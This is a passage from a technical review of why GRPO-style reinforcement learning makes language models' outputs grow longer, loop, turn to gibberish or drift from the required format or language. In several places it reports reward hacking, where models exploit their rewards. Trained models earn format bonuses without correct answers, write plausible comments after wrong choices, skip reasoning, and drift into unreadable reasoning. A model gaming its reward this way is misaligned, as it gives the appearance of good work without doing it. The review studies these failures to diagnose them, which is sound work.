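He and colleagues call their method unbiased, but they use the word differently from Liu, Chen and colleagues. Their proof assumes that the expected gradient is the same for responses of every length, which rules out the relation between length and correctness that causes the problem here. Their method corrects the tendency of GRPO's updates to shrink as answers grow. In its lowest-variance form, it gives responses the same relative weights as GRPO does, so it would still push length upwards in the worked group.

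With so many rules in use, the advice to practitioners is contradictory. Verma blames growing answers on giving every token equal weight, says Dr. GRPO removes this bias, and recommends averaging within each response. But Dr. GRPO removes the division by response length, which is the averaging Verma recommends. Verma's other advice, to read the trainer's code before trusting the published formula, is sound.

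Batch sizes, like loss averaging, can reverse the trend in length. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length* reports a preliminary experiment that sampled 512 prompts at a time and updated on 32 per step, giving 16 updates per batch. Answers got shorter and accuracy fell. When the sampling and update batches both had 64 prompts, answers got longer and accuracy stayed stable. The gap between the sampler's and the trainer's token probabilities widened in the first setting, so this training-inference mismatch may have contributed.

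### Does longer reasoning simply work better?

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* notes that the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero linked the model's increasingly long answers to greater accuracy on hard problems. If longer answers to the same prompt are correct more often, length covaries positively with advantage, so even a recipe with no length bias will lengthen answers. In that case the reward causes the growth, even though it doesn't measure length.

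For models that already reason at length, longer answers are often less likely to be correct. *Sample More to Think Less* (2025) looked at AIME 2025 questions to which a model had given both correct and wrong answers. In 72% of these questions, the longer answers were more likely to be wrong. Comparing answers to the same question removes most of the effect of difficulty. On questions like these, the scores alone should push the model towards shorter answers.

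But the same paper reports that responses from Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Microsoft's reasoning model, grew from 4,000 to 14,000 tokens in 100 steps of GRPO. That run used token-level normalisation, so GRPO's usual division by response length can't have caused the growth. A single run doesn't show what did. Also, the 72% figure comes from test questions, which may differ from the training prompts.

The paper's remedy was to sample more answers and train only on the shortest. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length* tried the simplest version, keeping the 8 shortest of 16 answers, and found that length grew more than without the filter. It attributes this to the filter also discarding long wrong answers, so that training never penalises them. That fits the worked group, where the 800-token wrong answer supplies most of the downward pressure under equal weights.

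The evidence that longer outputs are useful is better for very hard problems. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length* compared runs with different length controls on several benchmarks. On AIME 2025, the hardest mathematics benchmark in the comparison, longer answers went with higher scores for two models. Scores ranged from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. In most other cases, scores levelled off or fell at long lengths, and the paper suggests that even the longest answers on AIME 2025 had not reached that point. The comparison can't prove that the extra length caused the improvement, because a strong length penalty also changes what the policy learns.

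For the distilled model, accuracy peaked at an intermediate length. Beyond the peak, the most common answer to each problem was correct at least as often as before, but individual answers agreed with it less. Raising the evaluation limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens did not remove the pattern, so truncation was not the main cause. Longer reasoning apparently improved the most common answer but made individual answers less reliable.

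Both explanations can therefore apply to the same run. In Liu, Chen and colleagues' experiment, answers grew longer under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising quickly, which is consistent with useful reasoning. Under GRPO, answers kept growing after the rise in reward had slowed, and this later growth looks much more like an effect of the recipe.

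## Why do outputs become repetitive or collapse into nonsense?

When reward training goes wrong, a policy may repeat one sentence until it reaches the token limit, or write strings of unrelated fragments. Ng's comparison of scores is a good first check here too. If the repetitive or nonsensical text scores higher than ordinary responses to the same prompt, the reward is the likely cause. If it scores lower and still becomes more common, the recipe or the software is the more likely cause.

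This rule can fail in several ways. A policy may give the correct answer and then repeat it a hundred times. A pass-or-fail reward gives that response full marks, but it gives the same marks to a correct answer that stops, so it doesn't explain the repetition. A low score also doesn't rule out the reward as the cause. If a wrong answer scores −0.5 and an unfinished one scores 0, looping until the limit is the best available choice on a problem the policy can't solve. The reward is then the cause, even though the average score is low. A reward can also cause low-scoring loops indirectly, by making the policy so predictable that it can no longer break out of them.

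Loops and gibberish are easy to tell apart by their n-gram repetition rate and their probability under the policy. Both are high for loops and usually low for gibberish.

### Loops that come from the starting model

Drawing on earlier research, Wang, Zou and Min (2025) explain in *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* that a model becomes more likely to repeat a sentence each time the sentence appears again within a text. The effect is stronger for sentences that were likely in the first place.

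An invented example shows how quickly this can trap a model. Suppose that after one repeat the model has a 50% chance of moving on, and that this chance halves with every further repeat. The probability that it never moves on is

$$0.5\times0.75\times0.875\times\dots\approx0.29$$

If the chance of moving on started at 10% instead, 81% of these loops would never end. Anything that makes a policy's most likely continuation even more probable can therefore produce many more endless loops. *Greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable token, is the extreme case because it leaves no chance of moving on once repetition is the most likely continuation.

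Wang and colleagues found repetition loops in 75% to 80% of batch runs of a system that explains the program code behind financial transactions. The loops raised processing time from about 28 minutes to between 40 and 160. They replaced greedy decoding with beam search, which develops several candidate texts at once. The repetition disappeared when the search stopped as soon as it had five complete candidates, but without that stopping rule the repetition rate was still 60%. The model's weights were the same throughout, so a difference in decoding settings between two evaluations can look like an effect of training.

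Some models tend to loop before any reward training. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) tested 17 pretrained models from 96 random two-token starts each. At every step, Zúñiga picked the most probable next token given only the previous two. In eight of the models, at least 30% of the starts ended with one token repeating forever.

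The training text probably explains part of this. Vera Zúñiga describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained GPT-2 on more and less repetitive text, and the model produced more repetitive output when its training text was more repetitive. But the text can't explain everything. Among three models of roughly 400 million parameters trained on the same collection, 46% of starts ended in a self-repeating token with Pythia, compared with 1% with both RWKV and Mamba.

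The test provides little evidence about ordinary use, because it generates no normal text and gives the model only two tokens at a time. With a window of 16 tokens, the self-repeating endpoints disappeared in four of six models. An investigator who suspects that the repetition comes from the starting model should measure that model's repetition rate on the training prompts, using the same sampling settings as in training.

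### A reward that goes with more repetition

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories under different rewards. In the baseline, a judge model gave each story a single score against a whole checklist of qualities. In their method, a frozen copy of the starting model compared stories in pairs on one quality at a time, and a story's reward was its share of wins. They added a new quality every 100 steps, up to 13, and always gave half of the weight to the newest.

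The table shows the resulting models' repetition scores (lower is better) and how much of the policy's initial entropy remained at the end of training. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its choices.

| Model | N-gram repetition score | Entropy remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.51 | – |
| Single checklist score | 13.58 | 73% |
| Pairwise comparison with added qualities | 7.52 | 93% |

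Repetition rose by 18% under the checklist reward and fell by 35% under the new method. The checklist score rose almost to its maximum during training, but the stories' win rate against the starting model did not consistently improve. Motwani and colleagues interpret the extra repetition, and the stray non-English tokens in some stories, as reward hacking.

They may be right, but they don't report whether the judge scored repetitive stories higher than others. Scoring the same story with and without repeated phrases would test this directly. The comparison also changes several things at once. Pairwise scoring and the growing list of qualities are part of the reward, but the learning rate is part of the recipe, and the researchers tuned it for the checklist runs while using a default for their own method. They reported how individual components affected story quality but not repetition, so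 it isn't clear which change reduced repetition.

Those tests show that the reward can affect entropy. When the researchers kept pairwise scoring but used all the qualities from the start, entropy fell to 83% of its initial value within 300 steps. The checklist reward may therefore have increased repetition by making the policy more predictable, even if the judge never scored repeated phrases higher.

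The study is unusual in evaluating the text as well as the reward. Three professional annotators preferred the new method's stories to the starting model's in 70.5% of comparisons.

### How updates make a policy too predictable

The entropy of a policy's next-token choice is

$$H=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

where $s$ is the text so far and the sum runs over all possible next tokens $a$. With two tokens, entropy is 0.69 when both have a probability of 50%, 0.50 at 80% and 20%, and 0.06 at 99% and 1%. In *entropy collapse*, the policy concentrates on so few continuations that its samples lose their variety.

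Cui and colleagues explained this collapse in 2025 with a formula for how one update changes entropy. A language model computes a raw score $z(a)$, called a logit, for each token and converts the logits into probabilities. For a small update,

$$\Delta H\approx-\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\left(\log\pi(a\mid s),\,\Delta z(a)\right)$$

An update lowers entropy when it raises the logits of tokens that were already likely, and increases entropy when it favours unlikely ones. For two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20%, adding 0.1 to the likelier token's logit lowers entropy by about 0.022 nats, and adding 0.1 to the other's raises it by about the same amount.

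An ordinary policy-gradient step changes each logit in proportion to the token's probability times its advantage. Likely tokens therefore receive larger updates, and if they also tend to have positive advantages, entropy falls quickly. Some of this fall is desirable, since a policy that has learned the right answer should give it more probability. The optimal policy may also produce little variety, as the section on perfect optimisers explained. Later control runs with random rewards help show how much entropy changes without useful feedback.

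Low entropy makes sampling more like greedy decoding, so a policy that enters a loop is less likely to leave it. But low entropy doesn't always lead to loops, because a policy can also be almost certain of a short, correct answer. Low entropy is therefore a warning sign of repetition, and only measuring the repetition rate can confirm it.

Clipping also affects entropy, because its limits are ratios. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2% before its update stops, while a token at 80% can rise to 96%. In logits, these are increases of 0.18 and 1.79. The upper limit thus mainly holds back unlikely tokens, whose rise would have increased entropy. The lower limit mainly keeps unlikely tokens from falling further, which keeps entropy up. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Jaesung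 Park and colleagues that reports this pattern. The pattern is one reason to allow larger rises than falls, as DAPO does.

### When updates spread the policy too widely

Entropy can also rise sharply, and the policy then drifts towards gibberish. Even a small probability of nonsense tokens can do harm in long responses. If their combined probability is 0.1% at every position, a response of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one. The policy must then continue from text unlike anything it learned from, which makes further errors more likely.

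By the same formula, entropy rises when training repeatedly lowers the probability of likely tokens, as it does when common responses have negative advantages. Clipping should limit how far each batch of rollouts can move the policy, but Fontana and colleagues show that the optimiser's momentum can carry it past the limit. Most trainers use a version of Adam, which moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients, scaled by a running average of their squares. If clipping cuts the gradient to zero, the averages fade only gradually. On the $k$-th step after that, the size of the update relative to the last step before clipping is approximately

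$$\left(\frac{\beta_1}{\sqrt{\beta_2}}\right)^k$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ control how slowly the two averages fade. With values of 0.9 and 0.95, the first step after clipping is still 92% of its earlier size and the fifth is 67%.

This result is derived mathematically for an extreme case, without training runs to show how much it matters. Clipping acts on individual tokens, and tokens within the limits still supply gradients, which may push the weights in another direction. The effect should be small in runs with one or two updates per batch and larger in runs with many. A trainer could test it by measuring the probability ratios after the last update on each batch, since the clipping limits don't show how far the policy moved.

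Training on text that the current policy would hardly ever write is also dangerous. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) studies runs with very loose clipping, where the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability at sampling time could range from 0 to 5. Tokens with negative advantages and ratios close to zero were a warning sign of collapse. Leaving the tokens that came after them out of the update prevented the collapse, but leaving out the low-ratio tokens themselves did not.

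According to the paper, this happens because the loss multiplies each token's gradient by that token's own probability ratio. Tokens that have become very unlikely therefore contribute little, but the tokens after them can have normal ratios and receive full updates, even though the current policy almost never produces the text leading up to them. Training then keeps changing the policy's behaviour in situations that hardly occur, and these changes affect ordinary text because the model uses the same weights for all text.

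### When sampling and training software disagree

Software can create a similar problem even when the rollouts are fresh. The sampler, often a fast program such as vLLM, and the training program add up long lists of numbers in different orders. Because computers round the result at each step, the two programs can give the same token different probabilities, which is called training-inference mismatch. Most of the differences are tiny, but a few can change which token is ranked most likely. In one example from Qwen3-8B, the sampler continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training program gave the highest probability to a colon and a line break.

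*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of this mismatch by comparing two samplers, vLLM and VeXact, under the same reward and algorithm. VeXact, which was built for the paper, uses the same model code as the training program and always adds numbers in the same order, so the two programs give exactly the same probabilities, down to the last bit.

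The researchers began with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, and made a single update per batch, so clipping and stale rollouts couldn't explain any difference. The larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a *mixture of experts*, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. They trained it on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2024 every 20 steps.

| Run | Training reward | AIME 2024 reward |
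|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

The vLLM run began declining after step 280, while the VeXact run kept improving. The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which is not a mixture of experts, was also considerably more stable with VeXact. This is strong evidence that mismatch alone can ruin a run, because the reward and the algorithm were the same.

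The researchers then trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, making four updates per batch. GRPO needs to know how likely each token was when the sampler wrote it. A trainer can recompute that probability with the training program or use the value that the sampler recorded. Neither choice solved the problem:

- **VeXact:** training reward stayed at around 0.93.
- **vLLM with recomputed probabilities:** reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and then dropped to nearly zero soon after step 1,665.
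- **vLLM with recorded probabilities:** reward fell to about 0.4 and did not collapse further.

Recomputing the probabilities treats the responses as if the training program had generated them. Using the recorded values avoids that error, but the gradient still comes from the training program, so an update that makes a token more likely there may not make it more likely in the sampler. The researchers found that in the first ten steps of a run on school mathematics, 17.3% of token log-probabilities moved against the sign of the token's advantage, compared with none when they used VeXact.

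VeXact also remained stable in GRPO runs with two other random seeds, another training set and a small Llama model. All these experiments used mathematics problems, so the size of the effect on other tasks is unknown.

### Why the usual warning signs can miss it

When the trainer recomputed the probabilities, two standard estimates of KL divergence stayed nearly flat for about 700 steps, although the reward was already falling. Both estimates use the ratio $\rho$ between a token's current and old probabilities:

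$$K_1=-\log\rho,\qquad K_3=\rho-1-\log\rho$$

When the trainer recomputes the values, both probabilities in the ratio come from the training program, so the ratio can't show where the trainer and sampler disagree. Both estimates rose noticeably when the trainer used the sampler's recorded values instead.

The average can also be small when the two programs disagree sharply on a few tokens. Suppose they agree on every token except one in 10,000, where their probabilities differ by a factor of 2.7. That token adds at most 0.00007 to the average of $K_3$. The researchers found differences of about a factor of 2.7 even though the average was small, so the largest difference in each batch is worth recording alongside the average.

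The loss is an even poorer guide. Fontana and colleagues point out that GRPO's loss without its KL term is always zero on the first update of a batch, however good or bad the responses are, because the advantages cancel out.

The VeXact study shows that mismatch can destroy a policy's performance, but not what the broken outputs looked like. It measures reward, accuracy, probabilities and gradients, but not text quality, and a reward near zero could come from loops, gibberish or answers in the wrong format.

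### How a few bad tokens can spoil a response

*LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a model for text, images and audio, comes closer to explaining gibberish. During reward training on image questions, entropy rose along with the mismatch between the probabilities computed by the sampler and the training program, and the policy began writing garbled tokens. The developers traced the collapse of many responses to a few tokens, sometimes only one. The sampler could give such a token a probability above 0.4 while the training program gave it about 0.01. The average difference for the other tokens in the same response was around 0.001.

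They attribute this to numerical errors, which let the sampler choose tokens that should have been very unlikely. The model then generates the rest of the text from a context that includes the mistake. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* similarly found that the text after an unlikely token causes most of the damage.

The developers tried two common corrections, capping extreme probability ratios and removing the tokens that have them, but these delayed the explosion in entropy by only a few steps. They then filtered out data where the two programs' probabilities for a token differed by more than a set amount, and report that this kept the noisy data out of training.

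The evidence is weaker than in the VeXact study because the developers had no run without mismatch. They show that mismatch, entropy and gradient size rose together, and that a filter aimed at mismatch helped. Rising entropy could also have increased the mismatch. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that shows how:

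$$\frac pq-1=(1-p)\left(e^{\epsilon}-1\right)$$

The training program assigns a token probability $p$, the sampler assigns it $q$, and $\epsilon$ is the difference between their log-odds. At $\epsilon=0.5$, the ratio $p/q$ is 1.006 for a token with $p=0.99$ and 1.58 for one with $p=0.1$. The same difference in log-odds therefore shifts $p/q$ far more when the policy is uncertain. Mismatch could raise entropy, which could then worsen the mismatch.

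*LongCat-Next* mentions garbled text but does not measure how much of it there was. It judges the final model by benchmark scores.

### Can a correction replace exact sampling?

Multiplying each token's gradient by $p/q$ makes tokens the sampler chose too often count for less. This correction is right on average for the next token, but Yu and colleagues explain that it can backfire because a few very large ratios can dominate an update. In their measurements on a trained mixture-of-experts model, the upper bound on the error with the exact correction was more than 20 times as high as the corresponding bound without it. Mixture-of-experts models are especially vulnerable because a tiny rounding difference can send a token through different sub-networks.

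Their method, published in September 2026, caps the ratio at

$$1+\lambda(1-p)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strictness. With $\lambda=1$, for example, the cap is 1.01 for a token at 99% and 1.9 for one at 10%. This treats numerical disagreements of the same size alike, however confident the model was. On each of three mixture-of-experts models, the method had the highest average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks among the corrections tested. Yu and colleagues judged it by accuracy, so their results don't show whether it prevents repetition or gibberish.

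Another method from the same month, by Marek and Ryabinin, avoids probability ratios. According to the VeXact study, it estimates the part of each update that comes from mismatch and subtracts it. Marek and Ryabinin also found that PPO's clipping, which helps with stale rollouts, fails against numerical mismatch.

*VeXact* tested older corrections against its exact sampler. The best combination capped the ratios of individual tokens and rejected whole responses whose total mismatch was too large, and its reward stayed close to that of the exact run. This seems to contradict *LongCat-Next*, where similar corrections only delayed the collapse, but the difference may come from whether token mismatches are summed or averaged. For a token with $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.4$, the logarithm of $p/q$ is about 3.7 in size, which stands out in a sum over the response but adds only 0.0037 to an average over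 1,000 tokens. A cap on large values of $p/q$ doesn't catch this token either, because its ratio is only 0.025. Reducing the weight of the token alone also means the model still trains on the text after it.

Changes to the recipe can also help. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that mismatch changes as training proceeds, and counters it by halving the learning rate at regular intervals. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) reduces the random variation in gradients by choosing a better baseline for each token. If such changes prevent a collapse that exact sampling would also prevent, the software and the recipe caused it jointly, and fixing either is enough. Neither paper shows that the text itself stayed sound, although *The Optimal Token Baseline* reports that response length remained steady.

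## Why do outputs leave the required format, language or style?

To teach a format, trainers usually describe it in the prompt template. They also add a bonus to the reward when a parser finds the required tags in a response. The end-of-text token is part of the format too, because a response without one continues to the token limit.

A reward *favours* a departure from the required format, language or style if responses with the departure score higher on average than other responses to the same prompt. It merely *permits* the departure if both kinds of response score equally. In that case, something else has to move the policy, such as chance, the optimisation recipe or the tendencies of the starting model.

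### A format rule that looked like a length problem

Tang and colleagues compared two format rules on a base model with 104 billion parameters. The reward gave one point for a correct answer and one for the right format. Format A required only an opening tag for the reasoning and set no conditions on how the response ended. Format B required closed tags around both the reasoning and the answer, with the end-of-text token after the last tag. Responses that didn't stop properly received no reward.

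Under Format A, responses quickly grew longer while the reward stayed flat. The raw text showed that the model kept producing garbled tokens after the answer. From the length curve alone, this could have been mistaken for the effect of a biased loss. Switching to Format B stopped the growth in length.

An invented group of four responses shows what the stricter rule does. All four have the required tags, and the advantages follow GRPO's formula.

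| Response | Score under A | Advantage under A | Score under B | Advantage under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, then stops | 2 | +1 | 2 | +1.51 |
| Correct, then garbled text | 2 | +1 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Wrong, then stops | 1 | −1 | 1 | +0.30 |
| Wrong, then garbled text | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.90 |

When garbled text follows a correct answer, training under Format A reinforces that text as strongly as the answer, while training under Format B suppresses the whole response. Changing the reward removed the problem, so in that sense the reward was a cause of the extra length. But Format A only allowed the garbled text and did not encourage it, because stopping cleanly after the answer received the same reward.

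The growth that Format A allowed may have come from the starting model. Base models have learned to continue text, not to stop after an answer. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) found that three small base models answered a question and then kept inventing new questions and answers until they reached the limit. The optimisation recipe is another possible cause. Tang and colleagues' first training stage gave every token equal weight, and in a separate comparison this made reasoning longer, while dividing by response length kept its length flat. If the format runs used the same loss, it may have caused the growth.

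Besides changing the ending, Format B also marked where the answer was, which could help the answer checker, and made the accuracy point depend on stopping. Adding only the stopping rule to Format A would show whether that rule alone was enough.

A model can learn to stop after answering a question because of which answer the reward checks. Sullivan and Koller's reward checked the last answer in a response. They estimate that the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B solved about 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, but lost credit on 41% of the set by going on to write further questions and answers. Training raised its score from 20% to 79%, and about two-thirds of that gain came from learning to stop. A reward that checked the first answer would not have given the model an incentive to stop.

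### Earning the format bonus without the answer

Verma describes a common complaint in online forums that the format reward reaches its maximum while accuracy stays at zero. This happens when the problems are too hard for the model. Every answer is wrong, so only format distinguishes one response from another.

In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to read coordinates from pictures, with half the reward for correctness and half for format. Without the picture, the starting model was right only 0.3% of the time. A group of five responses would then contain a correct one at most 1.5% of the time, so nearly all differences in reward would come from format. Training on blank grey images barely improved the model's ability to find the right point. With real images and the same reward, accuracy on that task rose from 42.5% to 74% in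 30 steps, so the format bonus did not itself prevent learning.

Verma's remedy is to multiply the format score by correctness instead of adding it, so that a response gets no credit for format unless its answer is right. A stricter rule gives no credit even for a correct answer unless the format is also right. The table compares them, with 1 point for correctness and 0.5 for any format bonus.

| Response | Bonus added | Format counts only if correct | Answer counts only if formatted |
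|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, right format | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Correct, wrong format | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, right format | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, wrong format | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*RightDiff* (2026) supports Verma's advice. It trains a model to choose the better of two answers and to list the differences that matter. When the reward simply added points for the list, the model could earn those points with plausible comments even after choosing the wrong answer, and it performed worse.

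Early in training, every answer in a group may be wrong. Under Verma's rule, all the scores are then zero and the model learns nothing about format, whereas an added format bonus still teaches it something. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), for about 15 steps, a model trained on mathematics with a format-only reward kept pace with one rewarded for correctness, but it then barely improved up to step 100. These results suggest adding the bonus at first and making it depend on correctness once some answers are right.

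A strict format rule can backfire if the starting model can't follow it. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) compared a reward for correctness alone with one that also required the final answer in a box. With the box rule, Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly grew longer without getting better. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the rule from the start but did worse later in training. In Tang and colleagues' runs, a strict format rule instead stopped responses from growing, probably because it directly penalised failing to stop, while the box rule mainly withheld credit from correct answers that weren't boxed.

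A large format bonus can also discourage useful behaviour that risks breaking the format. *FrameThinker* (2025) trained a model to answer questions about long videos by requesting extra frames. A badly formatted request earned zero, and the model soon stopped making requests. Suppose guessing is always well formatted and right 30% of the time, while requesting frames gives valid output 60% of the time, and 60% of those valid outputs are correct. With one point each for format and accuracy, guessing earns 1.3 on average and requesting frames earns $0.6\times1.6=0.96$. Without the format bonus, guessing earns 0.30 and requesting frames earns 0.36, so requesting frames scores higher.

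*FrameThinker* therefore dropped the bonus, because the software already ended any attempt that made an invalid request, before it could reach a correct answer. *InftyThink+* (2026) also leaves out the bonus because its task enforces the format. Its model reasons in rounds, and a parser must read each round before the next can begin. Where the task doesn't enforce the format, a check can still be necessary. When *Think Twice* (2025) removed the format checks from the training of a reasoning reward model, the model skipped its reasoning and wrote only the verdict.

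### Why models mix languages

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. Its developers responded by adding a *language-consistency reward* for staying in the intended language. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that, in a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the language became steadily less consistent during training without this reward but stayed stable with it. Adding the reward left mathematics scores about the same and lowered coding scores slightly. The mathematics result suggests that the original reward mostly allowed language mixing rather than encouraging it, while the coding result hints that mixing may have helped a little.

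Some rewards clearly favour answering in a language other than the question's. *Think Natively* (2025) trained M-Thinker, a small model meant to reason in the language of the question. When the experimenters removed the language-consistency reward, accuracy rose and the model answered every question in English. Presumably it reasoned better in English, so the reward for correct answers favoured the switch even though it didn't measure language.

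Whether enforcing a language hurts performance depends on the task. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) trained a model to translate between Tibetan and Chinese, using a reward for preserving meaning. With all other settings the same, the model often mixed the two languages unless the reward also included language consistency. The combined reward also gave the highest similarity in meaning, so enforcing the language helped on this task.

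A language reward can fail if its detector is too crude. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) shows M-Thinker answering a mathematics question in Thai with text that switched repeatedly between English and Chinese. A detector that judged the whole response put the probability that it was Thai at more than 99.999%. This is a single example, but it shows how a reward meant to prevent language mixing can instead reward it. Checking smaller pieces of text would make this failure less likely.

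It is less clear why stray non-English tokens appear in stories from the checklist-trained model of Motwani and colleagues. In one sample, such a token appears in place of a length of time. The judge may have scored stories with these tokens higher, or it may have failed to detect them.

### Reasoning that drifts from ordinary language

Recent models sometimes write reasoning that people can't follow. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a sample from OpenAI's GPT-5 that includes the line "Ear illusions." They cite a 2025 study by Jose in which removing such passages considerably lowered performance. The passages apparently helped the model, so the reward may have reinforced them.

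Sullivan and Koller argue that a reward for final answers places no limit on such drift. They define language drift as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb E_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(P^{\text{HL}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right]$$

where $P^{\text{HL}}$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write. The expected reward depends only on the total probability of the correct answer,

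$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_z\pi(y\mid x,z)\,\pi(z\mid x)$$

where $z$ is the reasoning and $y$ the answer. The reasoning can change in any way that preserves this sum, so the drift can grow without limit while the reward never falls. Supervised training on written solutions does have a limit, because it pulls the model towards a fixed set of texts.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on language drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. Their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning, so it can rise even when the reasoning stays the same. Suppose people answer a question correctly 80% of the time, and a model writes exactly the same reasoning as they do. If the model is right 99.9% of the time, its drift is about 0.88. At 99.9999% it is about 2.26, and it keeps growing as the model gets closer to always being right. Sullivan and Koller accept this case as language drift,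 and they argue that on problems people usually get wrong, human-like reasoning followed by the right answer must have changed its meaning. The theorem still doesn't show that a model has to write unreadable text to earn more reward.

Their experiments test readability more directly. They trained three small base models on school mathematics, with reinforcement learning and with supervised training, using five random seeds for each. Other models then predicted the answer each solution would reach, given only part of the solution and not the question. For Llama and Gemma, solutions were harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised training, even at similar accuracy. For Qwen there was almost no difference.

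Sullivan and Koller attribute this to how new the task was to each model. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop, while Llama and Gemma had to learn new behaviour, and their language changed along with it. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the starting model when it can. But with only three models and one dataset, we can't separate the effect of the task's newness from other differences between the models. Supervised training also imitates written solutions, which may make the text clearer and explain part of the gap.

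### What moves a format that the reward doesn't protect?

Reinforcing a correct answer also reinforces its layout and wording. If several successful responses happen to share an unusual layout, the policy will use it more often, even if the layout had nothing to do with their success. *Controllable AI* (2026) states the general rule that a quantity the objective doesn't correct moves in whatever direction lowers the loss fastest.

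*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) describes a run that trained a model on Spider, a set of database questions, using a judge's quality score as the reward. None of the first 400 responses used a particular unwanted format, but 391 of the last 400 did. The final evaluation rejected that format and gave the model 0.0%. The judge's average reward fell from −1.10 to −1.41 over the same period, and the paper concludes that the judge merely failed to penalise the format.

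The run also shows why such drift can persist. By then, four answers to the same question almost always agreed, and 87% to 98% of groups had no reward differences to learn from. Entropy fell from 0.118 to 0.022, so the policy rarely sampled anything else. Average length rose from about 30 to 67 tokens, while the other Spider runs stayed between 21 and 41.

Explanations can drift in the same way. In *RightDiff*, models trained with and without a reward for the differences they listed chose the better answer about equally well, but without that reward, the quality of the lists kept falling over 200 steps.

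A KL penalty can limit drift that the reward neither favours nor penalises, because at the optimum, responses with equal reward keep their original relative odds. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective restores those odds. But the penalty can't correct a reward that favours the drift, and it may block useful changes. When Motwani and colleagues added a KL penalty to their method, its win rate against the starting model on one story benchmark fell from 73.9% to 50.5%.

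A poorly chosen template can cause format failures before training begins. DeepSeek-R1's template reduced Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy to zero. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, Liu, Chen and colleagues measured an accuracy of 33.1% with no template, 24.2% with Qwen's own and 7.9% with DeepSeek-R1's. They suspect Qwen's developers trained these models on questions joined directly to answers, which would make any extra wording unfamiliar. DeepSeek-R1's template helped the Llama and DeepSeek base models answer questions, so the problem was a mismatch between template and model.

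Reinforcement learning can repair this damage. After training on a suitable set of questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached about 40% under all three templates. Training on a narrow set of questions with DeepSeek-R1's template led to a lower final score.

The mismatch is often much smaller. *R³L* (2026) found that two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models lost about 7 percentage points on school mathematics when they had to use reasoning and answer tags instead of a box. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored nearly the same either way, and Qwen3-4B did better with the tags on several benchmarks. Timing helps to distinguish a mismatch from drift, because mismatch failures are present at step zero and usually become rarer, whereas drift grows during training.

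Responses cut off by a short token limit can also look like format failures. In Verma's first run on the Countdown puzzle, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every response before it could finish in the required form. Raising the limit to 1,024 reduced truncation to about 3%, and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3.

### How to tell favoured drift from permitted drift

The easiest test is to restore the required format or language in finished responses without changing their content, then score both versions. If the drifted version scores higher, the reward directly favours the drift. For the stories with stray tokens, an investigator could replace each stray token with a suitable English word and check whether the judge scores the original higher.

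Rewriting can't detect an indirect benefit. If a model solves more problems when it reasons in English, translating a finished solution into Thai changes neither its answer nor its score. The investigator has to make the model solve the same prompts many times in each language, using an instruction or fixed opening words, and compare the average rewards:

$$\Delta=\mathbb E\left[r\mid x,\text{drifted}\right]-\mathbb E\left[r\mid x,\text{required}\right]$$

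A positive $\Delta$ means that the reward favours the drift, while a value near zero means that the reward only permits it. The starting model or an early checkpoint is best for this measurement, because a later checkpoint has had more practice in the drifted style. Small samples can miss a real advantage, since detecting a difference of two percentage points when accuracy is near 50% takes roughly 5,000 responses in each style. Even smaller differences can affect training over many steps.

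The average reward over a run is weaker evidence of whether the reward favours a format. In the Spider run, the average fell as the unwanted format spread. But GRPO learns by comparing answers to the same question, and the unwanted format could still have scored higher within those groups. Scoring both formats on the same questions would show whether it did.

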